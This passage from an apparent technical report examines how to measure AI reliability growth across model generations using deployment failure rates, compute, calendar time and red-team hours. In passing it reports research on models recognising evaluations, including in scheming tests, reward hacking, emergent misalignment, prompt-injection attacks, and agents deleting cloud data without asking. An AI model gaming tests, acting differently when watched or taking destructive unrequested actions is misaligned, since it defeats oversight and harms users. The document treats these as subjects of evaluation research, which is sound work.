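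To find out why forecasts went wrong, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The model and the conversations were the same, so any gap between the replay rate and the live rate had to come from the simulated environment. They attributed most of their largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, to the simulation. Fixing this is partly an engineering problem, since a simulation has to imitate a browser or a file system whose contents keep changing.

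### Recognising a test

Models can often recognise evaluation episodes and may behave differently when they do, a problem that deployment queries largely avoid. Williams and colleagues showed transcripts to GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from real use or from an evaluation. It classified 5.38% of production conversations and 5.12% of simulated ones as evaluations. For traditional tests, the figure was between 98.9% and 100%, depending on the test. Exam-style questions and requests for a file with a conventional name made many of these tests recognisable.

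A model that can identify a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works. GPT-5.2 referred to an alignment evaluation in its reasoning in 26.8% of runs on one group of tests for scheming, but in 0.018% of production conversations. The researchers found no such references in the coding and mathematics tests. Failure rates from the scheming tests are therefore the most doubtful guide to behaviour in use.

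Replayed conversations may not keep this advantage with newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of coding tasks from OpenAI employees. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of evaluation in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original traffic. Several models had produced the original traffic, so the last figure isn't a strict comparison. Even so, a growth curve that combined replayed and live queries could mix two kinds of behaviour.

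### Variation within one deployment

The measurements after release are nearly suitable for a growth curve because the same kind of grading covers four successive models. The table shows failures per 100,000 turns for the five most common types of disallowed content in GPT-5's traffic. The study doesn't report how many turns each model handled, so the growth slopes assume equal totals. Each slope comes from a line through the first and last points.

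| Category | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | Growth slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 | −0.11 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 | 0.28 |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 | −0.40 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 | 0.32 |
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 | −0.61 |

On these figures, the models became better at refusing to help with crime and worse at avoiding hateful content. But reading the slopes this way assumes that a rate measured during a deployment is a property of the model. The study's most important result for reliability growth casts doubt on that assumption. Williams and colleagues broke the traffic down by week and found that failure rates often varied more within one deployment than between adjacent ones.

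That was true of the median category. But in the categories that varied most, those above the 75th percentile, changes between deployments were bigger, so the largest shifts tended to come with a new model. The weekly charts leave out GPT-5.4 because its data covered too little of its deployment.

Taken at face value, the result means that deployment queries fail the constant-rate test for a frozen model. There are at least three possible explanations:

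- Users may have asked for different things from week to week. A school holiday or an election could change the number of prompts likely to produce a given failure.

- The models may not have been frozen. OpenAI updated their system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message) and made other adjustments during the deployments. The researchers name this as a confounding factor. A new instruction about hateful content could change that failure rate overnight while the model's weights stayed the same.

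- Some of the variation may be chance. The GPT-5.2 sample has about 200,000 conversations over seven and a half weeks, or some 27,000 a week. If the weekly rates come from that sample, with one graded turn per conversation, a failure with a true rate of 10 per 100,000 turns would appear about three times in an average week. Counts between one and five would be unremarkable.

The study's analysis of forecast errors gives cleaner evidence about the first explanation. The researchers had GPT-5.4 answer two sets of conversation prefixes in the same simulated environment, one from GPT-5.2's deployment and one from its own. The model, instructions and tools were the same, but the failure rate for one category differed by a factor of about 2.5 between the two sets. That was the largest difference among the 20 categories, and chance may have contributed to it. Still, it suggests that a change in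 conversations alone can affect the failure rate per turn as much as a new model generation does.

A developer could separate the causes by replaying conversations. Replaying a fixed set of prefixes under each week's instructions would show the effect of the instructions, and replaying each week's prefixes under fixed instructions would show the effect of usage. The constant-rate test applies only to the second kind of replay.

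If usage does cause much of the variation, a larger sample of queries won't solve the problem. Suppose that weekly failure rates vary independently around a deployment's average, with a standard deviation equal to a fraction $v$ of that average. After $W$ weeks, the relative standard error of the estimated average is at least

$$\frac{v}{\sqrt{W}}$$

however many queries the model handles each week. With an invented $v$ of 40% and four weeks of data, about the period the GPT-5.1 sample covers, the standard error is 20%. For the difference between two such deployments it is about 28%, which gives a 95% interval of roughly ±55 percentage points. A new generation would have to cut the failure rate by more than half before an analyst could rule out ordinary weekly variation. An analyst who treated millions of queries as independent would instead report a very precise slope.

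### Changes in what users ask for

A long-term change in usage is harder to handle than weekly variation because it doesn't average out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model fails 5 times per million chats and 50 times per million agent tasks. When agent tasks make up 5% of queries, the overall rate per million is

$$0.95 \times 5 + 0.05 \times 50 = 7.25$$

When their share reaches 20%, the rate is $0.80 \times 5 + 0.20 \times 50 = 14$. Failures per query have nearly doubled, although the model has not changed.

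Real usage has shifted by similar amounts. Rijo examined files that OpenAI published in October 2026, which classify a million consumer ChatGPT messages for each month from July 2024 to September 2026. Writing fell from 34.1% of messages to 21.4%, and work-related use fell from 51.6% to 32.2%. Help with programming, mathematics and data analysis fell from 13.5% to 4.6%, while images and other media rose from 2.0% to 8.8%. The files exclude business accounts and the coding agent Codex, so some of the programming may have moved to Codex.

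A shift like this can also make an unchanged model look more reliable. If programming requests failed 30 times per million and all other requests failed 5 times per million, the fall in programming's share from 13.5% to 4.6% would cut the overall failure rate from 8.4 to 6.2 per million, an apparent improvement of 27%.

The remedy is to measure each kind of use separately and combine the rates with fixed weights. If $r_{k,g}$ is generation $g$'s failure rate on use $k$, and $w_k$ is that use's share in a chosen reference profile, the adjusted rate is

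$$R_g = \sum_k w_k\, r_{k,g}$$

The weights stay the same for every generation, so only changes in the separate rates can affect $R_g$. The next table adds two possible successors of the invented model. Its last two columns give the overall rate per million queries.

| Model | Failures per million chats | Failures per million agent tasks | With 5% agent tasks | With 20% agent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
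| Original | 5 | 50 | 7.25 | 14.0 |
| Better at both | 3.5 | 35 | 5.1 | 9.8 |
| Better at chats, worse at agent tasks | 3 | 60 | 5.85 | 14.4 |

The new model fails 30% less often at both kinds of task. If the share of agent tasks rises from 5% to 20% just as it is released, the unadjusted rate rises from 7.25 to 9.8, an apparent deterioration of 35%. The adjusted rate correctly falls by 30% with either set of fixed weights.

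The third model is 19% better than the original under the first profile and 3% worse under the second, so the comparison depends on the profile. A developer therefore needs to publish the separate rates along with the weights used to combine them, so that a company that uses mostly agents can apply its own weights.

Estimating a separate failure rate for each use requires enough failures in each. In a random sample of a million queries, 5% of them agent tasks, reviewers would expect only two or three agent failures. Sampling the two uses separately would help, since 500,000 agent tasks would produce about 25 failures.

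Reweighting can only correct for shifts in use between the chosen categories. If users give a better coding model harder programs to write, the work within the programming category will get harder, and the adjusted rate may rise for that reason alone. A new product can also create a kind of use that has no earlier rate for comparison.

Replaying the same tasks with both models deals with the first of these problems. For its system card, OpenAI had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produce a new final turn for 54,218 coding tasks from employees. An automated monitor flagged actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. It flagged 73 for Sol and 34 for Astra, a 53% reduction. A gap that large would be very unlikely if the two models were equally likely to take such actions.

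Because both models faced the same tasks, a change in usage can't explain the result. OpenAI cautions that its employees' work differs from outside use, so the 53% reduction is better evidence of a difference between the models than of the failure rate customers will see. The reduction was about 57% on tasks where neither model's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated, which suggests that Astra's greater awareness of evaluation doesn't explain the result either.

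A fixed set of tasks also becomes dated. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Their forecasts for three GPT-5-series models were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent traffic. The WildChat forecasts were still right 64% of the time about which of two models would do better. Outside researchers can use WildChat without access to a company's logs, so it is a useful but rough standard for comparing generations. A developer could keep an old profile for continuity and add a current one, running both on several generations so that the two series overlap.

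### Published volumes and user counts

Outsiders who want to plot reliability growth against queries need query counts, but few are public. Digital Trends' *OpenAI lifts the lid on ChatGPT’s daily prompt count* reports 1 billion queries a day in December 2024 and more than 2.5 billion later. The United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* dates the higher volume to mid-2025, when ChatGPT had over 700 million weekly users. Daily volume therefore grew by about 15% a month between those dates.

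Reporter.gr's *OpenAI*, a Greek news report that relays CNBC, gives a figure of more than 3 billion messages a day, also with about 700 million weekly users. The two totals may refer to slightly different dates or sets of products. No newer total appears to be public as of October 2026. OpenAI's Signals usage reports show each group's share of messages and rank countries by messages per person, but they don't give the total number of messages.

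Even the known totals and failure rates cover different models and periods. The rate of 35.2 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 turns comes from one "Thinking" model in March 2026, while the volume of 2.5 billion messages a day covers all of ChatGPT in mid-2025, so multiplying them to get 880,000 cases a day would be meaningless. The volume is more useful for showing scale. OpenAI reports that its simulations can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At 2.5 billion messages a day, a behaviour at that limit would occur 12,500 times daily.

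User counts are easier to find but make a poor substitute, because how much each person uses the model can change. OpenAI found that six months after signing up, people sent 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many distinct tasks. If the model's failure rate per message stayed the same, new users would each experience 50% more failures a day after six months, and an analyst with only a user count would conclude that the model had deteriorated.

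The definition of a user varies too. OpenAI reports weekly users while its competitors report monthly ones, so TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* warns against comparing the figures directly. In 2026 OpenAI announced that it had passed 1 billion active users, a total that combines ChatGPT, Codex and ChatGPT Work, according to businessnovinite.bg's *OpenAI има над 1 млрд. активни потребители за по-малко от 4 години*. Each person counts once in that total, whether they ask for one recipe or run coding agents all week.

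## Training compute and calendar time

Neither training compute nor calendar time measures how many opportunities a model has had to fail. Developers finish training a model before customers use it, and two periods of the same length can include very different numbers of queries. Outsiders may still want to use these measures as the exposure axis because few query counts are public, while release dates are public and researchers have estimated the training compute of many models. Training compute may also help explain why one generation fails less often than another, and calendar time is needed to calculate how much harm people experience in a year.

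### No failure intensity within a generation

Researchers usually count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP). Suppose a model took $10^{26}$ FLOP to train, and its users report 50 failures in the first month and 30 in the second. On a plot of cumulative failures against training compute, the points for 50 and 80 failures are both at $10^{26}$ FLOP. Failure intensity is new failures divided by new exposure, so it is undefined here because training compute didn't increase between the two months.

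An analyst can instead measure each generation's failure rate in another unit, such as queries, and then ask whether compute explains the differences:

$$\ln \lambda_g = A - \gamma \ln C_g$$

Here $\lambda_g$ is generation $g$'s failures per query, $C_g$ is its training compute and $A$ is a constant. Each doubling of compute multiplies the failure rate by $2^{-\gamma}$. The coefficient $\gamma$ describes differences between separate models rather than the effect of accumulated exposure, even though it resembles a growth slope.

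It is also hard to interpret, because compute has grown along with almost everything else. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has increased about fivefold a year since 2020. If better test suites halved failures per query every year, $\gamma$ would be $\ln 2/\ln 5$, or 0.43, even if compute contributed nothing. This is Sahal's result with compute in place of production. To separate the effect of compute from that of other improvements, an analyst needs models of different sizes that a developer trained in the same way at about the same time.

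### Compute per model and compute in total

Training compute doesn't always increase from one generation to the next. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 probably took less compute than the model before it. OpenAI had concentrated on post-training, which follows the pre-training stage where a model learns to predict text. For most earlier language models, post-training had used about a hundredth as much compute as pre-training. According to Epoch AI, new methods for training models to reason made it possible to cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold without losing performance.

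On an axis of compute per model, GPT-5 therefore comes before GPT-4.5. If GPT-5 fails less often, a line through the two points implies that more compute causes more failures. Adding up compute over all generations keeps the models in order but distorts the size of the effect. In the invented example below, every generation halves the failure rate. The last two columns show the implied change in failure rate per doubling of compute at each step.

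| Generation | Compute for this model | Compute in total | Failures per million queries | Per doubling of this model's compute | Per doubling of total compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 40 | | |
| 2 | 100 | 110 | 20 | −19% | −18% |
| 3 | 50 | 160 | 10 | +100% | −72% |
| 4 | 200 | 360 | 5 | −29% | −45% |

Total compute is a reasonable rough measure of a developer's experience if lessons from training one model carry over to the next. It is less clear what the total should include. Epoch AI's estimate covers only the final training run, and Epoch AI says GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI concluded in a separate analysis that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. Developers also learn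 much of what they know about training from experiments. It is also unclear whether a small model's total should include the compute used to train a larger model that wrote some of its training data.

The narrow range of training compute among recent models is a further problem. Epoch AI notes that most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. If failure rates fell by 90% while compute tripled, $\gamma$ would be 2.1, and each doubling of compute would appear to remove 77% of failures, though most of that effect would presumably come from better methods.

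Even less data is available for 2026 models. Epoch AI's summary of its findings lists the training run for xAI's Grok 4, a 2025 model, as the largest known, at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. Epoch AI had expected "GPT-6" to use more compute than GPT-4.5, but no public estimate appears to exist for GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes estimates of how much compute five large developers use for research, training and running models. An outsider could use such figures to add up a developer's research and training compute, but the total would cover all the developer's projects, not one line of models.

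### Counting only safety training

Compute spent on making a model safer seems closer to the corrective work that reliability growth is supposed to measure. Adversarial training, in which developers repeatedly attack a model and train it on the attacks, is a natural way to test this. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to text classifiers of many sizes, using tasks such as spam detection.

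Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed their data to find how much adversarial training each classifier needed to limit the success rate of attacks on the spam task to 10%. The classifiers had between 7.6 million and 2.6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. The compute needed scaled as the number of parameters to the power 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78), and the number of training examples needed scaled as the number of parameters to the power −0.42. A classifier ten times larger therefore needed about four times the compute but only 38% as many examples.

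The same amount of safety compute thus adds less robustness to a larger model. If a developer doubles its safety compute for a model with ten times the parameters, the axis shows twice as much corrective work, but by Canale's estimate the developer would need four times the compute to reach the same target. Canale makes no claim about frontier models, and the exponents may not apply to them because the training recipe varied with size. The conflict between compute and examples could still arise wherever larger models learn more from each example.

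*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes OpenAI's automated attacker, also called GPT-Red, which searches for prompt injections, or instructions planted in material a model reads. OpenAI trained it with roughly as much compute as it used for the reinforcement-learning stage of recent GPT-5 models. OpenAI had already used earlier attackers, trained with increasing amounts of compute, to help train each production model since GPT-5.2. In a test of models from GPT-5.3 onward, GPT-Red's success rate fell with each newer model and was below 4% for GPT-5.6.

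This trend is encouraging, but it doesn't give a growth rate per unit of safety compute. Safety compute and the rest of the training changed together, and OpenAI ran the tests itself with an attacker whose output had helped train GPT-5.6. (The model also resisted a set of human-written attacks from a 2025 contest, after the researchers corrected one grading error.) Much of the compute went into the attacker, which OpenAI can reuse to train several later models. Counting all of that compute toward GPT-5.6 would overstate how much its improvement required and understate how much the next model's did.

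More training doesn't always make a model more robust, either. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) tested an open model after each stage of post-training. The model resisted jailbreaks best after the stage in which it learned from example answers, and less well after two later stages, although its total training compute had risen. In another model, reinforcement learning aimed at safety made attacks harder overall but left some kinds of harmful answer much easier to obtain than others.

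The failure rate also depends on how much compute attackers use. Howe and colleagues found that when attacker and defender both doubled their compute, attacks succeeded more often, though the attacker's advantage shrank as models got larger. Safety compute is therefore best treated as a resource used to improve the model. Adversarial training does contain a usable exposure count, the number of attacks, because each attack is an opportunity for the model to fail. In the experiments that Canale reanalysed, each round attacked 200 examples. The number of attacks could go on the axis if their strength stayed the same, but in these experiments it increased from round to round.

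### How misbehaviour changes with scale

Comparisons within one model family come closest to isolating the effect of compute. Size in these comparisons usually means parameter count, which can stand in for compute when every model in the family was trained on the same amount of text.

A model's size alone is a poor guide to how well it resists attack. Howe and colleagues attacked classifiers that had received no safety training. On a film-review task, the attack almost always fooled the smallest model but succeeded less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one more than 50 times smaller. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a public contest to attack 22 models and finds only a limited correlation between robustness and size or capability. According to the paper, GPT-4.5 was about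 ten times larger than GPT-4o but not proportionally more robust.

Where larger models behave better, their safety training may be the reason. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) found that larger chat models resisted learning harmful behaviour during reinforcement learning. Two models of about 7 billion parameters without safety training did not, and behaved much like the smallest chat models. A regression on size alone would have attributed the effect of safety training to model size.

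Further training can also do more damage to larger models. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), researchers trained 13 models to write insecure code and measured emergent misalignment, meaning bad behaviour that spreads beyond the task a model was trained on. The misalignment was more severe in larger models (correlation 0.67), although models above 200 billion parameters accounted for most of the pattern. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a similar result for six models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters trained repeatedly on their own outputs. The added misalignment rose steadily with size, but the smaller models had complied with more harmful requests to begin with, which left them less room to get worse. If this pattern extends to ordinary retraining, a correction could have more side effects in each larger generation.

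Increasing a model's size can make the same kind of training less effective against one failure and more effective against another. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested methods that train a model to be more consistent. In models of 7 to 20 billion parameters, the training reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, in 58% of runs. At 70 billion parameters, it reduced reward hacking in no runs. The training reduced emergent misalignment in 61% of runs on the smaller models and in all ten runs at 70 billion parameters.

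Scale may also change which failures remain. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) sampled many answers to each question from models in one family. Larger models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions but tended to become less consistent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. A developer's models could therefore fail less often as they scale, while their remaining failures on hard tasks become harder to reproduce and correct.

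Given these results, a single $\gamma$ for all failures would average effects in different directions. Estimating $\gamma$ separately for each kind of failure is more informative, preferably with safety training as a second explanatory variable. Four or five generations are too few to estimate both $\gamma$ and the effect of safety training reliably, so the evidence has to come from families of models that researchers train for this purpose.

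### What a month contains

Calendar time has none of the measurement problems of compute, since everyone agrees on the date. Musa's objection, that it counts idle time, still applies. A monthly count of reported failures in deployment is a product of three quantities:

$$\text{reports} = \text{queries} \times \text{failures per query} \times \text{share of failures reported}$$

The number of failure reports equals queries times failures per query times the share of failures reported, so the continuous growth rates of these three factors add up to the growth rate of reports. For example, if queries grow at a continuous rate of 6% a month, failures per query fall at 5% and the share reported rises at 3%, reports grow at 4% a month. An analyst who sees only the reports can't tell this product from one whose failures per query rise at 4% a month while use and the share reported stay constant.

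The number of failures found in testing likewise depends on how much testing the developer does. A team that doubles its red-teamers in March will probably find more failures that month, even if the model hasn't changed.

Release schedules also affect how much reliability improves per year. Suppose that each new generation halves failures per query. The failure rate falls by 75% in a year if releases come every six months, and by 94% if they come every three months. Users do benefit from the faster schedule, so the yearly figure is right for them, but it is misleading as a measure of the corrective-action loop because each round of correction was equally effective in both cases.

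### Incident databases

Public incident databases are the longest-running records of AI failures in calendar time. The AI Incident Database indexes harms and near harms from AI systems in real use, mostly from news reports. Its editor, Daniel Atherton, publishes quarterly summaries, including *AI Incident Roundup* (2026), which covers May to July 2026. The table shows how many incident numbers the database added each quarter. The February to April count is calculated from the incident numbers in the quarters before and after it.

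| Quarter | New incident numbers |
|---|---|
| August to October 2025 | 101 |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 108 |
| February to April 2026 | 109 |
| May to July 2026 | 148 |

The last quarter's total is 36% higher than the previous quarter's. On a Duane plot in months, that increase would look like deteriorating reliability, but incidents can enter the database long after they happen. Only about a third of the first 122 entries in the latest batch have an incident date between May and July 2026, and one concerns a scam dated 2020.

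Editorial choices also affect the totals. After seeing reports of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election, Atherton searched older local coverage for earlier cases. At least 15 of the 148 new entries concern Kosovo, and without them the quarterly increase would be 22%. Atherton warns that such clusters don't measure how often harms occurred. He also told Time that the longer-term rise in incidents partly reflects greater media scrutiny, and that journalists cover only some incidents.

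Many entries aren't the kind of model failure that a growth curve should count. Scams and impersonation are the largest group in the latest batch, with 27 entries, and in many of these an image or voice generator probably did what its user wanted. Only 11 entries fall under agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse, and these involve several companies' products, so few would be left for any one line of models.

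Other databases have different weaknesses. The OECD's monitor collects incidents and hazards from news articles. One listing from September 2026 shows about 17,629 results, more than ten times as many as the AI Incident Database, while another, whose newest entry is from the same week, shows about 17,048. The entries include a Chinese minister's warning about AI and a study of agents in a simulated environment, neither of which is a failure in ordinary use. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes using language models to classify incidents and acknowledges that they sometimes invent details or cluster their severity ratings. Changing the classifier could therefore create a trend in the ratings.

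Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* notes that the AI Incident Database keeps adding incidents to earlier years. Recent years are therefore probably less complete than older ones, which could make a real increase look smaller.

None of these series records how much AI was being used. The OECD reports that incidents have fallen as a share of AI news, but that ratio would also fall if newspapers published more articles about AI companies' share prices. The databases are more useful as catalogues. A single well-documented incident shows that a kind of failure can happen, and developers can add it to their tests.

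A population is a better denominator for harm. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported on 7 October 2026 that the risk of a cyber incident for American adults had not risen since Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Risk per person over time is close to what the public wants to know, though it can't show how any particular model contributed.

### From failures per query to harm per year

The best argument for calendar time is that people experience harm in it. A hospital has to treat everyone injured this year, however many queries went well. Laws take effect on fixed dates, and insurers and regulators commonly think in annual losses. For these purposes, an analyst has to convert the failure rate per query into failures per day or year:

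$$\text{failures per day} = \text{failures per query} \times \text{queries per day}$$

At one failure per 10 million queries, 1 billion queries a day produce 100 failures a day, or 36,500 a year. If one failure in 1,000 injures someone, that is about 36 injuries a year. The next table shows what happens as use grows.

| Queries per day | Failures per day at 1 in 10 million | Rate needed to stay at 100 a day |
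|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 100 | 1 in 10 million |
| 2.5 billion | 250 | 1 in 25 million |
| 10 billion | 1,000 | 1 in 100 million |

To keep yearly harm constant, failures per query must fall by the same factor as use grows. ChatGPT grew about 15% a month in early 2025, so failures per query would have had to fall by 13% a month to offset that growth. If failures per query follow a power law in cumulative queries, they can't fall fast enough to offset steady exponential growth in use, as derived earlier. Once traffic levels off, any positive reliability growth slope reduces daily failures.

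Someone who sends 10 queries a day to this model has about a 1 in 2,700 chance of at least one failure in a year. Total harm rises if more people sign up or if existing users send more queries, but each user's risk rises only in the second case. A yearly limit therefore needs to specify whether it applies to a person, a product or society.

To plan for a deadline, a developer has to convert queries into calendar time. With a growth slope of 0.5, a developer halves its failure rate by quadrupling cumulative queries. That takes about 14 months if cumulative queries grow by 10% a month, compounded continuously, and 7 months if they grow by 20%. The developer can fit the curve in queries and then use a traffic forecast to estimate the date. If the forecast is wrong, the developer can revise the date without refitting the curve.

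Yearly limits on severe failures imply extremely low rates per query. If a regulator allowed one such failure a year from a model that handles 1 billion queries a day, the permitted rate would be one in 365 billion queries. To show with 95% confidence that a frozen model met this limit, a developer would need about 1.1 trillion queries without a severe failure, and reviewers would have to detect any that occurred. At that volume, this would take three years of deployment.

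## Fitting growth when most of the evidence comes from deployment

After several releases, a developer may have a few thousand red-team hours on record and many millions of queries. The simplest way to use both is to add them on one axis:

$$s = \text{queries} + k \times \text{red-team hours}$$

The conversion factor $k$ is the number of queries equivalent to one red-team hour. Its value can determine whether the developer appears to be improving.

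### Adding red-team hours to queries

In an invented example, at the end of three successive generations, cumulative queries reach 1, 10 and 100 million, cumulative red-team hours reach 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000, and cumulative failures from both sources reach 60, 120 and 240, respectively. The table shows least-squares fits on logarithmic scales for three values of $k$.

| Queries per red-team hour | Cumulative exposure (millions) | Growth in exposure | Growth slope |
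|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1; 10; 100 | 100-fold | 0.70 |
| 10,000 | 21; 50; 160 | 7.6-fold | 0.32 |
| 100,000 | 201; 410; 700 | 3.5-fold | −0.10 |

Failures quadruple between the first generation and the third, so the slope is positive if exposure more than quadruples, which happens for any $k$ below about 48,000. If an hour counts as zero queries, the developer outperforms NIST's best industrial programmes, but if it counts as 100,000, reliability is getting slightly worse.

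The pooled total also does not show where the failures came from. Suppose the 240 failures were divided as follows. The last column is failures per hour divided by failures per query, which gives the number of queries that would produce as many failures as one hour.

| Generation | New hours | New queries | Red-team failures | Deployment failures | Queries per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 1 million | 50 | 10 | 2,500 |
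| 2 | 2,000 | 9 million | 40 | 20 | 9,000 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 90 million | 30 | 90 | 15,000 |

Failures per query fell by 90% while failures per red-team hour fell by only 40%, so the conversion factor $k$ rises sixfold and no single value describes all three generations.

### Estimating the conversion factor

One way to estimate $k$ is to find faults that appear in both streams while the model is frozen. If a fault caused 6 failures in 2,000 red-team hours and 3 in a million queries, one red-team hour is equivalent to 1,000 queries for that fault. Because the counts are small, the 95% interval is wide, from about 200 to 6,200.

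The faults that appear in both streams are also unrepresentative. The estimate leaves out faults that only red-teamers trigger, which have a very high conversion factor, and faults that only users trigger, which have a very low one. Matching faults across the streams is also difficult. An analyst may be able to trace two failures of a conventional program to one faulty line of code, but has to judge whether two bad answers from a language model share a cause.

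Reweighted tests avoid the matching problem. In the earlier reweighting example, 500 tests covered a risky category that made up 1% of real use. It would take about 50,000 user queries to produce 500 of that kind, so each test counts as 100 queries for failures in that category. The other 500 tests covered the remaining 99% of use, so each counts as only about one query. If the testers recorded how they chose the cases, the analyst can estimate failures per query directly from the weighted results without choosing an overall $k$.

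OpenAI's data show how unstable the factor can be for real models. Williams and colleagues report the share of "challenging prompts" that each model failed, along with its failure rate in deployment. Dividing the first by the second gives the number of ordinary turns that one such prompt was worth:

| Category | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 1,180 | 1,280 | 800 | 1,230 |
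| Hate | 1,030 | 420 | 120 | 150 |
| Harassment | 750 | 420 | 340 | 330 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 370 | 690 | 580 | 0 |
| Sexual content | 78 | 125 | 44 | 61 |

The factor is fairly steady for violence, but for hate it fell by almost 90% from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, failures on the hate prompts dropped from 15.9% to 2.1%, while the failure rate in deployment only halved. An analyst who kept using GPT-5's factor would have overstated the exposure from each hate prompt about ninefold for GPT-5.2 and about sevenfold for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 failed none of the prompts on non-violent wrongdoing, so their factor was zero, even though the model still failed in that category in deployment.

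Several things can change the factor between generations. Developers train against the failures that testers report, which makes old attacks less productive. New attack tools help testers find more failures per hour. Changes in what users ask for alter the failure rate per query, and therefore the factor, even if red-teaming stays the same.

### Separate curves with shared parameters

The alternative is to fit a separate curve to each stream. In the invented example, the growth slope is 0.20 for red-team failures against hours and 0.46 for deployment failures against queries. These slopes can both be correct, because resistance to attack and reliability in ordinary use can improve at different rates.

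Separate curves make poor use of sparse data, so an analyst may want each stream to inform the other. A simple model gives each stream its own level but the same improvement in each generation $g$:

$$\ln \lambda_{R,g} = \alpha_R + \theta_g, \qquad \ln \lambda_{D,g} = \alpha_D + \theta_g$$

Here $\lambda_{R,g}$ is failures per red-team hour and $\lambda_{D,g}$ is failures per query. The analyst estimates the conversion factor, $e^{\alpha_R - \alpha_D}$, from the data. The model still assumes that the factor is constant, but the analyst can now test this assumption. It fails in the invented example, where the factor changes sixfold, far more than chance would produce with these counts.

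A looser model lets the two streams improve by similar but not identical amounts and estimates how similar those amounts are. The more failures a stream has, the more its estimate depends on its own data rather than on the shared trend. But three generations provide very little evidence about how similar the trends are, so the result depends heavily on what the analyst assumed beforehand.

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, describe a related approach from the nuclear industry. It treats the failure rates of several similar systems as draws from one distribution. Assessors use data from the older systems to help estimate that distribution, which they then use in assessing a new system. Littlewood and colleagues see two main drawbacks. An assessor has to state prior beliefs about the distribution's parameters,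 which is very hard to do realistically. The older experience also has to be entirely appropriate to the new system, which they consider especially hard to demonstrate for software.

### Detection that falls behind traffic

Because queries usually grow much faster than red-team hours, deployment soon dominates any pooled curve. The slope then depends on how many deployment failures the developer notices. Let the detected share fall as a power of cumulative queries, $q(s) = c\,s^{-d}$. The intensity of detected failures is

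$$q(s)\,\lambda(s) = c\,s^{-d} \times a\,b\,s^{b-1} = a\,b\,c\,s^{(b-d)-1}$$

This is also a power law, with a growth slope of $1 - b + d$. The fitted slope is therefore too high by $d$, and the Duane plot doesn't reveal the error because it is still a straight line.

The slope of 0.70 in the first table could arise even if the model never improves. Suppose the number of conversations reviewed doubles whenever traffic grows tenfold. Detected failures then double as well, while the reviewed share falls by a factor of five, so $d$ is $\log_{10} 5$, or 0.70, which accounts for the entire slope. Using reviewed conversations instead of all queries as the exposure axis would give a slope of zero.

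User reports are harder to correct because nobody knows how many conversations users checked for mistakes. A developer can estimate the share of failures that users report by auditing a random sample of conversations. Suppose one audit finds 200 failures, 10 of which users had reported, and a second audit, after a tenfold increase in queries, finds 200 failures, 4 of which users had reported. The reported share has dropped from 5% to 2%, so $d$ is about 0.40. If all the deployment failures in the invented example came from user reports, the slope would shrink from 0.46 to 0.06. This correction is uncertain because it depends on 14 reports.

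False alarms have the opposite effect. If an automated grader wrongly flags 10 turns in every 100,000 and the true failure rate falls from 40 to 10 per 100,000, the recorded rate falls from 50 to 20, so a fourfold improvement looks like a 2.5-fold one. Zhao warns that people can mistake a change in the grading rules or the graders for a change in reliability, and that agreement among graders can't reveal a bias they all share. Regrading a stored sample of old conversations with each new grader would expose such a change, if privacy rules let the developer keep the sample.

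### Delays, new safeguards and staged release

Reports take time to arrive, so the newest generation's count is usually the least complete. If 30 of the third generation's 90 deployment failures haven't yet reached the developer, the count is 60 and the growth slope rises from 0.46 to 0.52. Waiting fixes this but delays the analysis. Another solution is to count only failures reported within the same limit for every generation, say 30 days of occurring. Each report also has to be assigned to the model that produced the failure, even if that model is no longer in service when the report arrives.

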